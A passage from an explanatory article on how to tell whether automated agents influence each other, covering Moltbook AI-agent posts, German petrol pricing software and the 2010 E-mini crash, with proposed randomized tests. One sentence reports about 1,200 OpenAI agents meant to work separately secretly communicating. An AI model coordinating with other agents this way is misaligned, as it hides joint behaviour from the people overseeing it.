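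For part of their evidence, they compared the meaning of posts across days. They turned each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings, and averaged the lists for each day. After the launch, the daily averages were nearly identical from one day to the next, although individual posts still differed greatly from each other.

A stable average is what one would expect even if no agent ever read another's posts. Let *s* be the typical similarity between two posts and *n* the number of posts a day. If each day's posts are independent draws from the same mix of topics, the similarity between two daily averages is about

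$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

With *s* = 0.1, this is 0.53 for 10 posts a day and 0.9996 for 20,000. Individual differences cancel out, as they do in any large crowd. Comparing what individual agents wrote before and after they received votes or replies therefore gives more useful evidence.

De Marzo and colleagues emphasise the similarities with human communities, but these are also weak evidence of influence. For example, if the site moves older posts down the page, they will get fewer comments even if the agents don't influence each other. The two papers also cover different periods. Li and colleagues published their paper in February, less than four weeks after the launch, so it can't rule out slower changes. De Marzo and colleagues had eight months of data but mainly studied activity across the whole platform, not whether one agent changed another.

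Li and colleagues probably have the better case so far, at least for the first weeks. AI agents may still be able to influence each other. Agents settled on shared names in the naming game, but the game rewarded them for matching. An agent on Moltbook has no such reward unless its owner's instructions create one, and an owner can also tell it never to change its views.

Human prompting therefore affects the evidence in both directions. If 88 accounts praise the same idea on the same morning, they may have persuaded each other, or they may run on the same model and have reacted alike to the same news. One owner may also have told them all what to write, or written the posts without using any agent. The public record would look much the same in each case. Li and colleagues assume that no people take part in the conversations, but a platform that can't verify its accounts can't guarantee this.

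Developers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that agents are separate when they aren't. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately turned out to be communicating, so nobody could treat their actions as independent.

### What would settle the question of cause

The three records have different gaps.

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
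| E-mini orders and trades | Nearly every action in one crash | A comparable afternoon without the sale or the false orders |
| German petrol prices | Every price change at thousands of stations | Which stations used software, and how it worked |
| Moltbook posts | What each account published | Who decided what to write |

The gap in the petrol data would be the easiest to fill, because software suppliers know who their customers are and when they started. A competition authority that could demand these records could check how often the inferred dates were right and whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. It could also run copies of the programs against each other to see whether they punish price cuts or just match them.

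Moltbook's operators could directly test whether a comment influences agents by showing it to some, chosen at random, hiding it from others, and comparing what the two groups write. Random choice would spread the owners' instructions evenly between the groups. The operators would need to know who owns each account so that they could put accounts with the same owner in the same group. Otherwise, an owner who saw the comment through one agent could change the instructions of agents in the other group. Researchers would also need private logs of each agent's instructions and output to find out who actually wrote a post.

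The crash of 6 May 2010 happened only once, so more data can't show how the day would have gone without the fund or without Sarao. Simulations can explore this, but they need rules for how thousands of other traders would have reacted, and the firms involved have not published their programs. Aldrich and colleagues' simulation is useful evidence that a large sale can produce such a crash when traders are already nervous, but it can't rule out that something else also contributed that afternoon.
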